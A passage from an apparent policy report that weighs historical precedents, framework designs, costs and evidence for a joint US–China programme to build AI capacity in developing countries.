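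Since then the two powers have moved further apart on the UN's role. On 23 September, two days before the Washington summit ended, France convened the Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Kratsios gave his warning against a drift towards global governance there, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Five days later a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether the new dialogue with Washington would be a sufficient framework for global AI governance. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said China wanted to continue the dialogue but still regarded the UN as the main channel, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

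By November the consensus of 2024 had ended. A General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on the UN's role in civilian AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Zambia, one of the four original co-sponsors of both 2024 drafts, abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take part properly in the next Global Dialogue.

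The vote is limited evidence of opposition to the proposal's content. Canada, Australia and New Zealand said their objections were mainly procedural, and some of the opposition may have been to Russia as the sponsor. The United States, under the Trump administration, and China were also both among the 86 countries that endorsed a general declaration on AI in New Delhi in February, though it contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Washington mainly resists a governing role for the UN, so it might respond differently to a framework that gave the UN only practical tasks.

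### Joint aid projects, 2012 to 2017

The two countries' record of practical work together comes from outside AI, and most of it from Barack Obama's presidency.

| Project | Start | Division of labour | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training Afghan diplomats | 2012 | Beijing and Washington each hosted part of a short course | Ran for several years; the Afghan republic fell in 2021 |
| Farming in Timor-Leste | 2013 | Specialists from both countries worked with local farmers on food crops | Stayed a pilot |
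| Ebola in West Africa | 2014 | Each ran its own clinics, laboratories and supplies, with some coordination | The epidemic ended in 2016 |
| Africa's disease control agency | 2015 | American specialists and money; a Chinese headquarters building | Opened in 2017; the building became a dispute |

The Afghan course was tiny, with about 15 young diplomats in the first group. It was also easy to run, since each government only had to teach its own half. Both wanted a stable Afghanistan, and neither was selling anything. A course for officials who test AI models could work the same way, with some weeks in each country and no transfer of hardware. Its content would be more contentious than diplomatic protocol, which is much the same everywhere, because Chinese and American instructors might disagree about which chatbot answers are unsafe.

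In Timor-Leste, a poor country of a little over a million people that imports much of its food, farmers benefited slightly. Three governments had to agree on work that one aid agency could have done alone, and reaching agreement took a lot of effort relative to the size of the project. China's stated rule also requires the recipient to propose, agree to and lead joint projects of this kind. This protects the host country from deals made without its consent, but it also means that neither power can start a joint AI project in Kenya, for example, unless Kenya asks both of them.

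The Ebola response was far larger. The epidemic killed more than 11,000 people, nearly all in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. The United States concentrated on Liberia, where it sent nearly 3,000 troops to build treatment centres, move supplies and train health workers. China sent more than a thousand medical workers and other specialists to the region, set up a laboratory in Sierra Leone, and built and staffed a 100-bed treatment centre in Monrovia, Liberia's capital. The United States spent roughly twenty times as much as China.

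The two governments mostly did similar work side by side and tried not to get in each other's way, so this was hardly a joint programme. That was enough, because Chinese and American clinic beds served the same purpose and neither country needed the other's to work. Working separately is harder with AI aid, because a ministry whose software runs only on one supplier's chips can't easily use the other supplier's data centre, whereas two clinics can follow different manuals.

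Ebola was also easier for the United States and China to cooperate on because it had started in neither country. Covid-19 was a greater danger to both, but it emerged in China, and in 2020 the two governments spent much of their energy blaming each other for it. A serious AI accident would probably be more like Covid-19, because the model involved would most likely come from an American or Chinese laboratory. Ebola is therefore a better precedent for joint work on dangers that neither country caused, such as using AI to forecast floods or detect crop disease.

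During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2015, USAID and China's commerce ministry signed a memorandum of understanding on development cooperation. It set up regular exchanges between them and endorsed joint work on subjects such as food security and health. The memorandum is the closest the two countries have come to a general framework for helping others, but it produced little. Officials had about 16 months to use it before Trump first took office. His administration treated China as a competitor in its 2017 national security strategy, and in 2018 Congress created the Development Finance Corporation partly to offer an alternative to Chinese lending. China moved responsibility for aid policy to a new agency the same year. USAID has since closed, so the American signatory no longer exists to revive the memorandum.

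US–China cooperation on the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention deteriorated, but the agency survived. In 2015 both governments promised to help the African Union set it up. The United States provided expertise and funding, and China agreed to build the headquarters in Addis Ababa. By 2020 American officials were objecting that China might use the building to access African health data. China finished it anyway in early 2023, and the agency kept working with both countries. It could do so because it belonged to the African Union, which could work with each donor regardless of relations between them. A jointly supported data centre would raise more suspicion than a health agency's offices, because its whole purpose is to store and process data.

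### Smallpox and IIASA

The United States and the Soviet Union helped eradicate smallpox even though they were more hostile to each other than Washington and Beijing are now. In 1958 the Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed that the World Health Organization (WHO) eradicate the disease. The campaign went slowly until 1967, when the WHO stepped it up under an American doctor, Donald Henderson. Smallpox was then still infecting more than 10 million people a year. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. The United States contributed money and specialists, and led the work in West and Central Africa. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

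The WHO was a neutral host for the United States and the Soviet Union in the campaign to eradicate smallpox. The tasks were easy to divide, since Soviet vaccine worked just as well when an American team delivered it. Both countries also stood to save money, because they could stop vaccinating their own people once the disease was gone.

Supplying smallpox vaccine had almost no commercial stakes, because one successful vaccination protected a person for years and nobody needed the vaccine after eradication. Countries that took Soviet doses did not become Soviet customers, whereas countries that receive AI aid usually come back to buy parts and updates. Some AI aid is closer to the vaccine, such as a public collection of speech in a local language, which any developer can use.

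The WHO is a less promising host today because the Trump administration has taken the United States out of it. The smallpox campaign did not depend on the two sides trusting each other, or make them trustworthy. While Soviet factories were supplying vaccine, the Soviet military was secretly developing the virus as a weapon. A joint AI programme for farmers or clinics could likewise succeed without either government learning anything about the other's military AI.

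The second precedent is the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute that opened near Vienna, in neutral Austria, in 1972 after years of talks between Washington and Moscow. It was set up to study problems that industrial countries shared, such as energy and pollution, and had a Soviet chairman and an American director. Its members were scientific academies and similar bodies, so governments were involved only indirectly. Its model of acid rain later helped European countries from both blocs negotiate cuts in sulphur pollution.

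The National Interest's *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?* proposes an AI safety institute modeled on the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), funded by both governments and staffed by researchers from around the world. It argues that spying never became a major problem at IIASA because the institute did no secret research, and that most work on AI alignment (making systems pursue the goals people intend) is also public. That argument is weaker now that some American testing is secret and laboratories withhold much of what they know about their newest models. But many of the questions a developing country may have involve no secrets, such as how well a model gives medical advice in Hausa, and a shared institute could study these without either power losing anything.

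IIASA also nearly lost the United States, one of its founders, in the early 1980s. The Reagan administration, suspicious of scientific exchange with Moscow, stopped paying for American membership, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences kept the country in with private money. The institute survived because it had other members and because a private body could legally take the government's place. An AI institute funded by only two governments would lack both protections.

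### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the main precedent for two rivals agreeing on the conditions under which other countries may have a powerful technology. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the core of the treaty between themselves and submitted separate but identical drafts in August 1967, much as the United States and China published near-identical passages on AI in 2026.

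The treaty left room for suppliers to undercut each other on safeguards. In 1974 India, which had not signed it, tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The United States, the Soviet Union and five other suppliers began meeting in London the next year, and in 1978 they published common conditions for nuclear exports so that no seller would win a contract by asking for weaker safeguards. This is the closest precedent to a joint framework as defined here, because rivals that still competed for customers accepted rules about what they would sell and to whom.

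The United States and the Soviet Union had a strong reason to cooperate on nuclear exports, because every additional nuclear state would have made the world more dangerous for both, and reactor sales were a small part of either economy. China and the United States have less reason to worry about most other countries' AI. A Brazilian language model would not concern either of them much, and each worries far more about the other's models. Their shared interest in keeping dangerous capabilities from terrorists is also harder to act on, because Chinese companies give away some of the world's best models, while no nuclear supplier ever gave away enriched uranium.

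Inspection is the other difficulty. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and its inspectors can weigh, count and seal nuclear material. Stealing nuclear material leaves less of it behind, whereas a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place. Advanced chips are more like plutonium because they are physical, expensive, hard to make and countable. An AI version of the bargain could therefore offer a country chips for a large data centre in return for inspections of how it uses them. But it would not constrain a country that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a few dozen chips it already owns.

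The treaty has worked better than many people expected. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear-armed countries by the 1970s, and today there are nine. Some of the credit belongs to American protection, which persuaded allies such as Germany and Japan to do without their own weapons. But Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until 1991, and North Korea accepted civilian nuclear help under the treaty before announcing its withdrawal in 2003.

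Many developing countries also resent the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because the nuclear powers kept their weapons and tightened controls on exports. An AI bargain drafted by the two leading powers would invite the same complaint, and Beijing would find it awkward to answer because it has told developing countries that they have a right to AI capability. China itself once attacked the treaty as a way to preserve the superpowers' monopoly, and joined only in 1992.

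## What a joint framework would have to contain

Several experts have proposed that China and the United States work together to help developing countries with AI. Most of these proposals are only a few sentences in an article about US–China relations, and they don't say who would pay, who would hold the data or what would happen if one side left. A working framework has to specify all three before anyone buys chips.

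### The published proposals

Gu (2024) made one of the earliest suggestions for a joint framework in *U.S. and China should have a open-minded AI discussion*, written for the Institute for China-America Studies (ICAS), a Washington think tank, a month after the Geneva talks. Gu argued that the two governments would find it easier to talk about public services in poor countries than about security. Gu suggested that the UN or the World Bank could lead a framework, "assisted by Washington and Beijing", that would advise developing countries on AI policy but not provide money or equipment. The United States could share what it was learning about protecting workers from automation, and China could share its experience as an early regulator of AI.

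According to a second ICAS essay from that year, the two countries might be useful partners because American companies lead in models and chips and Chinese companies lead in applications. The essay cites a RAND count of 155 Chinese AI projects in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. China's open-weight models have since made that division less clear, though it still holds for chips.

*Aiding one and all*, a 2024 China Daily article by Sun Chenghao and Sun Yuhan of Tsinghua University, goes furthest towards a joint framework. It proposes that China and the United States set up training platforms for researchers from developing countries. After agreeing on standards for infrastructure and interfaces, the two countries would build AI infrastructure jointly with developing countries and share computing power over a network. Local people trained along the way would help the host country run its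 AI industry independently. Agreeing on standards first makes sense, because equipment built to incompatible standards would be hard to share. But the article doesn't specify who would pay, who would control the data or how either power could withdraw.

The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) records more practical terms, which American and Chinese former officials, scholars and business people agreed on in Washington the same month. They wanted American and Chinese hardware and software to keep compatible interfaces so that a third country could buy from both. They also favoured publishing tender documents and contracts, training local workers, and sharing knowledge about aid. They suggested joint ventures in third countries only for electric cars and charging stations. They recommended that third countries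 relax rules requiring data to stay in the country. That might lower those countries' costs, but it also suits companies that sell cloud services, and a government worried about foreign access to its data has reason to refuse.

The list for third countries did not reappear a year later. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2026), from the October 2025 round in Beijing, deals mostly with the United States and China. It recommends joint research on AI for health care, work on shared data sets, and test methods that are compatible without being identical. The one idea for other countries that remained was common standards for next-generation (6G) mobile networks, which would let those countries combine Chinese and Western equipment.

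Sun Chenghao's proposals have also become more cautious. *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026) suggests pilot projects under existing UN frameworks, on subjects such as disaster management, farming, infectious disease forecasts and basic education, together with more sharing of open-source technology. It no longer includes the jointly built data centres proposed in 2024. Sun also denies that the two countries would be forming a "G2" to run the world's AI. In *Great Power Rivalry, Shared Responsibilities*, Sun asks only for "some degree of parallel action" on global risks and notes that developing countries want public goods from both powers without having to align with either.

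MacCarthy and Schonander can imagine the US–China talks growing into a network of specialists from many countries, with no regulatory role and no link to WAICO, the Chinese-led AI organisation. Countries would join to compare ways of reducing risk, but the network would not build AI capability for them. The Center for American Progress wants both governments to declare the latest research on aligning and controlling AI a public good that everyone should share. A developing country could use this research if it had people who understood it.

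In September, developing countries called for a greater role in shaping the rules for AI, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). Sharma and Munga (2026), in *South-South AI Collaboration*, argue that these countries should bring their own priorities and money to any partnership, because cooperation could otherwise deepen their dependence. They draw on older aid projects. Farming methods that Brazil developed for its own savannah contributed to soil degradation and water stress in parts of Africa until farmers and researchers in Mozambique and Zambia adapted them. An Indian network for distance teaching and medicine in Africa suffered delays and confusion over who was responsible for what. The United States and China, as rival donors, would have even more roles to sort out.

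### Three versions and seven questions

The proposals mix three arrangements that work quite differently.

- **Coordination:** each power keeps its own programme, budget and suppliers. Both give notice of their projects, use common technical interfaces, teach a shared syllabus and apply a shared safety test.
- **Pooling:** both powers pay into a fund, and a neutral body decides how to spend it.
- **Joint projects:** both powers supply parts of the same facility or service in one country.

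Coordination, pooling and joint projects differ in what the host country signs. Under coordination, it signs separate contracts with American and Chinese suppliers. Under pooling, it signs a grant agreement with the shared fund. For a joint project, it signs one contract that binds both the United States and China.

Each version has to settle seven questions. No published proposal answers them all, so the table gives one workable set of answers.

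| Question | Coordination | Pooling | Joint projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the projects? | The host, from separate offers | The fund's board, after the host applies and independent experts review the plan | The host proposes, and both powers must accept |
| Who pays? | Each power for its own projects | Both powers and other donors, through the fund | Each power for the part it supplies; the host for running costs |
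| Whose chips and models? | The host's choice, within export rules | Chips from whoever wins an open tender; open-weight models | One chip supplier, named in the contract; open-weight models from either country |
| Who holds the data? | The host | The host; the fund sees only results | An operating company that the host owns |
| Who tests safety? | The host's testers, using the shared test | A laboratory hired by the fund | The host's testers, with observers from both powers |
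| Which uses are barred? | A short common list, plus each supplier's own terms | One list in the grant agreement | One list in the contract, checked against usage logs |
| How does a party leave? | Six months' notice, after which it finishes existing contracts | It stops making pledges but cannot take money back | A year's notice, and it hands over spare parts, passwords and manuals |

If the framework required notice of projects before they were signed, an American company might have to tell Beijing about a bid, and a Chinese competitor could undercut it. Publishing tenders and contracts, as the track two group recommended, avoids this because every competitor learns the terms at the same time. The two governments could then limit their notices to the location, size, purpose and technical interfaces of signed projects. Even these notices would prevent some waste. The United Nations' *Innovative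 voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) warns that the growing number of AI funds could duplicate each other's work and produce many pilots that nobody expands.

The shared list of banned uses would have to be short. Both powers oppose helping terrorists make biological weapons or letting criminals attack a power grid. They are unlikely to agree on surveillance, because Chinese companies sell face-recognition systems to governments that the United States criticises for using them. Under coordination, an American supplier could refuse such work on its own equipment. A fund or a joint project needs a single list, so if the two powers couldn't agree on face recognition, the host country's law would have to settle the question.

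Without a common list, a malicious user could look for whichever country's models have the weakest restrictions. Kyle Chan calls this "safety arbitrage" in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* (Hass and Chan) and proposes non-binding guidelines for frontier models in both countries to prevent it. The same guidelines could serve as a first draft of the list for third countries.

### A computing centre for 30 million people

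Suppose the government of a country of 30 million people wants a public computing centre with 1,000 AI chips. Each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts with cooling, so the centre needs 1.4 megawatts. Running all year, it uses about 12,300 megawatt-hours, which costs about $1.2 million at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Electricity is a small part of the total cost. Suppose each chip costs $50,000, including its share of the servers, network and building. Suppose also that the centre employs 60 people at an average of $40,000 a year and trains 200 more each year at $10,000 each. Actual costs vary widely with the chip and the country.

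| Item | Calculation | Cost over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and building | 1,000 × $50,000 | $50 million |
| Staff | 60 × $40,000 × 5 | $12 million |
| Training | 200 × $10,000 × 5 | $10 million |
| Electricity | $1.2 million × 5 | $6 million |
| Total | | $78 million |

That is about 50 cents per inhabitant per year. Nearly two-thirds of it is for equipment, so most arguments about money will be about chips.

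Ghana, a real country of similar size, has at most about 34.5 million people, judging by the 38 million mobile subscriptions that MyJoyOnline (2026) reports, which is more than 110 for every 100 people. Its government plans to spend $250 million on an AI computing centre and another $20 million to carry out its AI strategy, according to the Information Services Department's *Gov’t to Invest $250 Million in World-Class AI Computing Centre*. The invented centre would cost less than a third as much as Ghana's. The difference is hard to explain because, as Tech Labari's *Ghana Announced a $250 Million AI Compute Center. The Details Are Scarce* (2026) reports, the government has published little about what it will buy.

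A thousand chips can support a lot of use if the country only wants to run and adapt models. Each copy of Kimi K3, the large Chinese open-weight model, needs about 28 chips, so the centre could run 35 copies. India's government subsidises access to a public pool of about 18,000 chips, according to Sharma and Munga. The hypothetical centre would have nearly three times as many chips per person.

The centre still couldn't train a frontier model. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second in practice, the centre would do about 1.3 × 10²⁵ in a year. A training run of 10²⁶ calculations, which some frontier models already exceed, would take it about eight years. The safety rules for a centre of this size should therefore focus on how people use and modify existing models.

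### The centre under coordination

The simplest division of labour under coordination has one supplier provide the computing centre. For example, the host buys 1,000 American chips through the American export programme, and China separately trains engineers and helps them adapt an open-weight model for farmers and clinics. The host's staff run the model on the American chips and test it before any ministry uses it.

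This works until Chinese engineers need to use the machines. Washington's November chip rule could then apply. A few training sessions would probably stay below the rule's limit on computing power for Chinese companies, but adapting a large model might exceed it. The host can reduce the risk by having its own staff do all the work on the American chips while the Chinese trainers teach on smaller computers elsewhere.

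A host that wanted 500 chips from each country would run into trouble earlier, when it installed the software. Programs for Nvidia's chips normally use Nvidia's CUDA software, while Huawei's Ascend chips use a different system. Common programming tools hide some of the difference, but engineers still have to tune their programs for each type of chip. In practice, the host would have two small centres, each with its own spare parts, and couldn't easily combine the centres for one large job.

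Compatible interfaces would solve only the technical part of this problem. Hass and Chan note that Washington has discouraged third countries from relying on Ascend chips by raising the risk of sanctions. A host country whose American and Chinese systems worked well together might still have to shut one of them down.

### The centre under pooling

The UN Secretary-General's report contains the most complete design for a pooled AI fund, though it wasn't designed for two rivals. Donors, UN bodies and representatives of the recipients would sit on a steering committee. Independent experts would assess the projects, and the fund would publish its contributions and decisions. It would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and close once it had met its goals. Payments could depend on results. For example, a computing centre might get the money for its second 500 chips only after the first 500 were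 in regular use.

The invented country's application could fail at the first step. The UN report sorts countries into five levels of AI development and would have the fund concentrate on the lowest. For those countries, it recommends a small amount of local computing power, supplemented by cloud services. A national centre with 1,000 chips seems closer to the middle level. The money would also be tight, because $3 billion split evenly among the 92 countries that the UN classes as vulnerable is about $33 million each, less than half the centre's five-year cost.

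The two powers would also have to agree on who runs the fund. WAICO isn't neutral, since the United States is not among its founders (Washington Examiner, *China built an AI empire for the global south*, 2026). Beijing might object to the World Bank, one of Gu's suggestions, for the same reason, because the United States is its largest shareholder. Regional development banks may be easier to agree on. Both countries are members of the African Development Bank, which is starting an AI programme in five countries with the UN Development Programme (Whitehead, *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*, 2026).

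Pooling already works between friendly governments, at least when neither hopes to sell its own chips to the recipient. Britain and Canada, for example, jointly fund a £58 million programme that is paying for a cluster of AI chips at the University of Cape Town, according to the university's *UCT to lead Africa's first higher education dedicated AI compute initiative* (2026).

If China and the United States were the donors, the arrangement would probably break down when the fund bought the equipment. Suppose each pays half of the $78 million. If an American company wins the tender, American suppliers receive up to $50 million, $11 million more than the United States paid in, and China will have spent its $39 million largely on its rival's products. If Huawei wins, the positions reverse. The fund could use American money for the chips and Chinese money for staff, training and electricity,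 but the United States would then pay $50 million and China $28 million. Each country would also be choosing what its money bought, which would defeat much of the purpose of pooling it.

China could pay part of its share by cancelling debt instead of sending money to the fund. Under one of the UN report's options, a creditor country cancels some of a poor country's debt on condition that the debtor spends the savings on AI capability. Developing countries owe China a lot of money, so China could make a large contribution this way. Washington might object that China was claiming credit for cancelling loans that would never have been repaid.

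A fund that promises grants based on future contributions may be unable to pay them if a donor leaves. The UN report suggests copying vaccine bonds. Governments make legally binding pledges to pay over 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank sells bonds backed by those pledges, so the money is available at once. If the United States or China left an AI fund financed this way, it would still owe what it had pledged. This would protect the host country but make both governments more reluctant to join.

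China and the United States could contribute things a foundation can't, above all export licences and agreement on which equipment a grant may buy. Money alone isn't a strong reason to involve both countries. AsiaOne's *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality* (2026) reports that the foundation has pledged $1 billion to widen access to AI. That is as much as the lower target for the entire UN fund.

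### The centre as a joint project

In the joint version, a Chinese company builds the centre and its power supply and cooling, and an American company supplies the chips. The host country owns the company that operates the centre, and both China and the United States send instructors.

The host can control access even if it doesn't own the machines. In India's public pool, private companies own and run the hardware, while the government decides who may use it and at what price. Start-ups, researchers and universities get subsidies of up to 40 percent, and companies building foundational models from scratch can have the full cost covered. The participating companies give the government a stake of about 2 to 4 percent. Sharma and Munga caution that India has a large budget and more bargaining power than most countries, but a smaller country could still write the same separation between ownership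 and control of access into its contract.

The joint project runs into difficulty when the American chips arrive in a building where Chinese contractors are working. In May, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it would be "dumb" to sell the most advanced technology to "a country that could reverse engineer it and leapfrog it", according to Fudan University. He was talking about sales to China, but officials who take that view would probably not let Chinese technicians work unsupervised with the chips in a third country. The Chinese side might worry that the American equipment was collecting information about its staff.

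The contractors could finish the building and leave before the chips were delivered. But cooling systems need regular maintenance, so the host would have to train its own engineers to do that too. Each of these precautions separates the two powers' work further, until the joint project is almost the same as coordination.

The two companies would still depend on each other's equipment. If the Chinese cooling failed and the American chips overheated, the damage could run to tens of millions of dollars. The contract would have to specify who would pay, and the companies would probably disagree about whether the cooling or the chips' installation was at fault.

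A joint project is also easier to stop. Suppose each power independently has a 10 percent chance of leaving within five years. The chance that at least one leaves is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 percent, and in a joint project either departure could halt the centre. If the powers instead ran separate but coordinated programmes, the host would have a 1 percent chance of losing both. In practice the decisions wouldn't be independent, because a quarrel between Washington and Beijing could drive both out at once. But coordination would still leave the host better off if only one left.

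Spare parts can give the host some time. If 5 percent of the centre's chips, or 50, failed each year, a stock of 100 spares would last two years and cost up to $5 million. The host would still have to get software updates from the supplier or do without them.

Sun's small pilots avoid many of these problems. A flood-warning service might need only a few dozen chips, which the host could rent, and the United States and China could both contribute weather data and forecasting software. If either left, the host could continue with what it had already received. The project would be fully joint, but it would do much less for the host's AI industry than a computing centre.

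### Why tests, language data and skills are easier to share

Copying a test or a set of recordings costs almost nothing and leaves the owner with the original, but a chip can be in only one data centre at a time.

A shared safety test could start with reliability, one of the risks on which Siddiqui and colleagues found the most agreement between Chinese and American documents. Suppose native speakers write 1,000 questions about crops and medicines and grade each model's answers. If a model gets 5 percent wrong, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points. The test could reliably distinguish that model from one that gets 8 percent wrong, but not from one that gets 6 percent wrong. Both countries could publish the method without revealing anything about weapons or military systems.

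A common test would also help Chinese and American developers. An opinion article in China Daily warned that a serious AI accident could lead third countries to impose duplicate testing requirements that slowed both sides' companies, and a test that many countries accepted would spare developers some of that work. Agreement would be harder on political questions, since a Chinese tester might fail an answer about Taiwan that an American tester would pass. The host country could leave such questions out of the shared test and set its own.

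Language data usually belong to the host country and its people, so neither power has to give up much. More than 30 institutions contribute texts to LatAm-GPT, a Latin American language model project, under licences that set out how developers may use them. The contributors normally keep ownership, and the shared collection has passed 8 terabytes, according to Sharma and Munga. Either power could pay for similar work in the invented country and publish the results for both to use.

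But the recordings that help a farmer talk to a chatbot can also help a government transcribe tapped phone calls. A licence can forbid that use, but nobody can take the recordings back from an agency that ignores the licence. The people who collect the recordings may therefore have good reason to keep some private, even though the two powers could easily share them.

Skills are easy to share because an engineer can work with equipment from both countries. On 2 September, G20 innovation ministers, including those from China and the United States, agreed on workforce development, according to the Washington Examiner. A shared syllabus could cover running a data centre, adapting a model, testing it and negotiating supplier contracts. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) also recommends training government officials and strengthening regional networks for AI policy, so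 that countries needn't build all the expertise alone.

Training is partly marketing, because an engineer who has used only Nvidia's or only Huawei's software is likely to recommend it to the next employer. A shared syllabus would have to teach tools that run on both companies' hardware, so the US and China would each lose some of the commercial benefit of offering the course. Instructors from the host country's universities could teach the general parts, while the suppliers taught only what their own equipment required.

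Researchers in the US and China collaborate more than those in any other pair of countries, including on AI safety, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) argues that their joint research on AI governance has intensified during Trump's second term while cooperation between the governments has broken down. This is encouraging for shared tests and courses, which researchers could largely write themselves. It is weak evidence about cooperation on chips, because only governments can grant export licences.

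Frontier models are the hardest to share. A host can download China's open-weight models without a joint framework, but American companies mostly sell access to theirs by subscription, as The Next Web (2026) notes. If an American company put the weights of its best model in the host's centre, a rival that stole them once would have the model permanently. The host would therefore have to rent the American model, and it could lose access at short notice. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, an American export-control order restricted foreign access and the company withdrew the model, as MacCarthy and Schonander recount. The government has since lifted the controls.

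## Whether a joint framework would do good

The argument for a joint framework is that many countries lack the means to use AI well or to oversee it, and that separate help from the United States and China wastes money or leaves a host country with systems that don't work together. On this view, one framework would avoid the waste and spread safety practice along with the technology, and working on it would give the two governments a practical reason to keep talking.

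The evidence for these four premises is uneven, with plenty of data on the shortage and very little on the waste. Even if all four are true, a joint framework could still leave the host country worse off by reducing rivalry between its suppliers, which is one of the few advantages a small country has.

### Who has the chips, the skills and the money

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates from an American research institute, tracks AI chips using customs and production records. As of 27 October 2026, 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips China makes itself. That leaves roughly 18 percent for all other countries.

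The UN panel's figures of 75 and 15 percent are based instead on the 500 largest AI supercomputers. A list of supercomputers misses machines nobody has reported, while customs records can miss smuggled chips. Epoch AI separately estimates that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, so China's share is especially uncertain. By either method, the rest of the world has between a tenth and a fifth of the total.

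Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* puts Africa and Latin America together at 3 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, although more than a quarter of the world's people live there. Only 32 countries host specialised AI data centres, and hosting one doesn't mean controlling it. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of all AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

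To measure skills, the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) uses a commercial database of 658,000 people with a record of advancing AI. In 2025 the United States had 220,520 of them and India had 50,460, which is roughly eighteen times as many in the United States relative to population. Between 2011 and 2024, India had an average net loss of about 200 of these people a month, while the United States had a net gain of almost the same size. The figures on movement exclude China.

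Investment is even more lopsided. The World Bank projects that five American companies will invest about $775 billion in 2026. For scale, that is more than Argentina's economic output in 2025.

None of this stops people from using AI. Middle-income countries produced more than 40 percent of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Vietnam, according to the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025). Indermit Gill, the bank's chief economist, says in *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) that developing countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit. Many of them need more basic infrastructure. In sub-Saharan Africa, nearly a third of rural schools lack reliable electricity and more than two-thirds lack dependable internet. Providing these services would help with much besides AI, and it doesn't depend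 on cooperation between Washington and Beijing.

The gap in oversight is harder to work around. In a survey the World Bank cites, 43 percent of data protection authorities in low-income countries strongly disagreed that their budget was sufficient, compared with 15 percent in high-income countries. In 2024 a UN advisory body found that 118 countries had joined none of the seven non-UN international AI governance initiatives it examined. A farmer can use a foreign chatbot, but a regulator without testers can't tell whether its advice is safe. So the first premise holds, though it supports training people to test and run AI more than it supports building large data centres.

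### Little evidence of waste

A country that buys each layer of its AI from a different supplier may end up with parts that don't work together or that fall under conflicting rules from two foreign governments. The World Bank warns of both problems and describes how they could arise, but doesn't measure the harm they have done. Its stronger warning is about a "fragmentation doom loop", in which many countries each try to build a complete AI industry at home and all end up with smaller markets and higher costs. A joint offer from two foreign suppliers wouldn't fix that, because their competition for the same ministry doesn't cause it.

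Both powers have large projects in Kenya, but in January 2026 only the Chinese-financed data centre existed, so there was no duplication. There is more overlap in farming software. Besides Penn State's app in Kenya, a South African company that Nvidia supports sells pest monitoring, and Chinese universities have worked with Cairo University on detecting pests and diseases, according to *The United States, China, and AI Competition in Africa*. Some of that work is probably redundant, but not all of it, since the crops and languages differ and farmers may benefit from a choice of tools.

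CSIS makes the strongest claim about lock-in, writing in a 2025 study that governments in poorer countries "must choose" between Western and Chinese systems. Meta, which was promoting its own open models, paid for the study. The claim poorly describes what governments do. African countries use both, and in 2024 ASEAN issued statements on AI cooperation with the US and with China (Vota 2025, *Why We Must Move Past US-China AI Cold War Binary Thinking*). Lock-in is more plausible for hardware, because Huawei's and Nvidia's chips need different software.

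The clearest loss on record came from corruption in Indonesia, not from the US–China rivalry. Indonesian officials took kickbacks to rig the tender for a temporary national data centre, costing the state an estimated 140.8 billion rupiah, or roughly $9 million. Publishing tenders and contracts would help prevent that kind of waste, and Indonesia could do it without an agreement between the United States and China.

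The second premise is therefore plausible, but little evidence supports it. Although it may become more important as countries buy more equipment, for now it can't justify giving up much.

### A common floor for safety

Britain or Singapore could teach a ministry how to test a model, but neither could stop an American or Chinese supplier from offering to skip the test. If one supplier insists on three months of testing and the other promises to start immediately, a minister with an election coming may well choose the second. The best reason for involving both the United States and China is that they could remove this temptation by requiring the same minimum test of their suppliers.

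Host countries face a similar temptation. The World Bank fears that without agreed minimum standards, developing countries will drop safeguards to attract foreign investment. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposes a single international instrument that would combine a common framework for evaluating frontier models with fairer access to the technology. Combining the two makes political sense because governments are more likely to accept evaluations if they also gain fairer access.

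It is less clear how much governance practice the two countries could pass on together. The World Bank sees more common ground than people usually assume, and compares China, which has binding rules for generative AI, with California, which passed 13 AI bills in 2025. However, California is a state and does not conduct US foreign policy. The shared minimum would probably cover little beyond reliability at first, but that would still help a clinic that wants to know how often a model gets a dose wrong.

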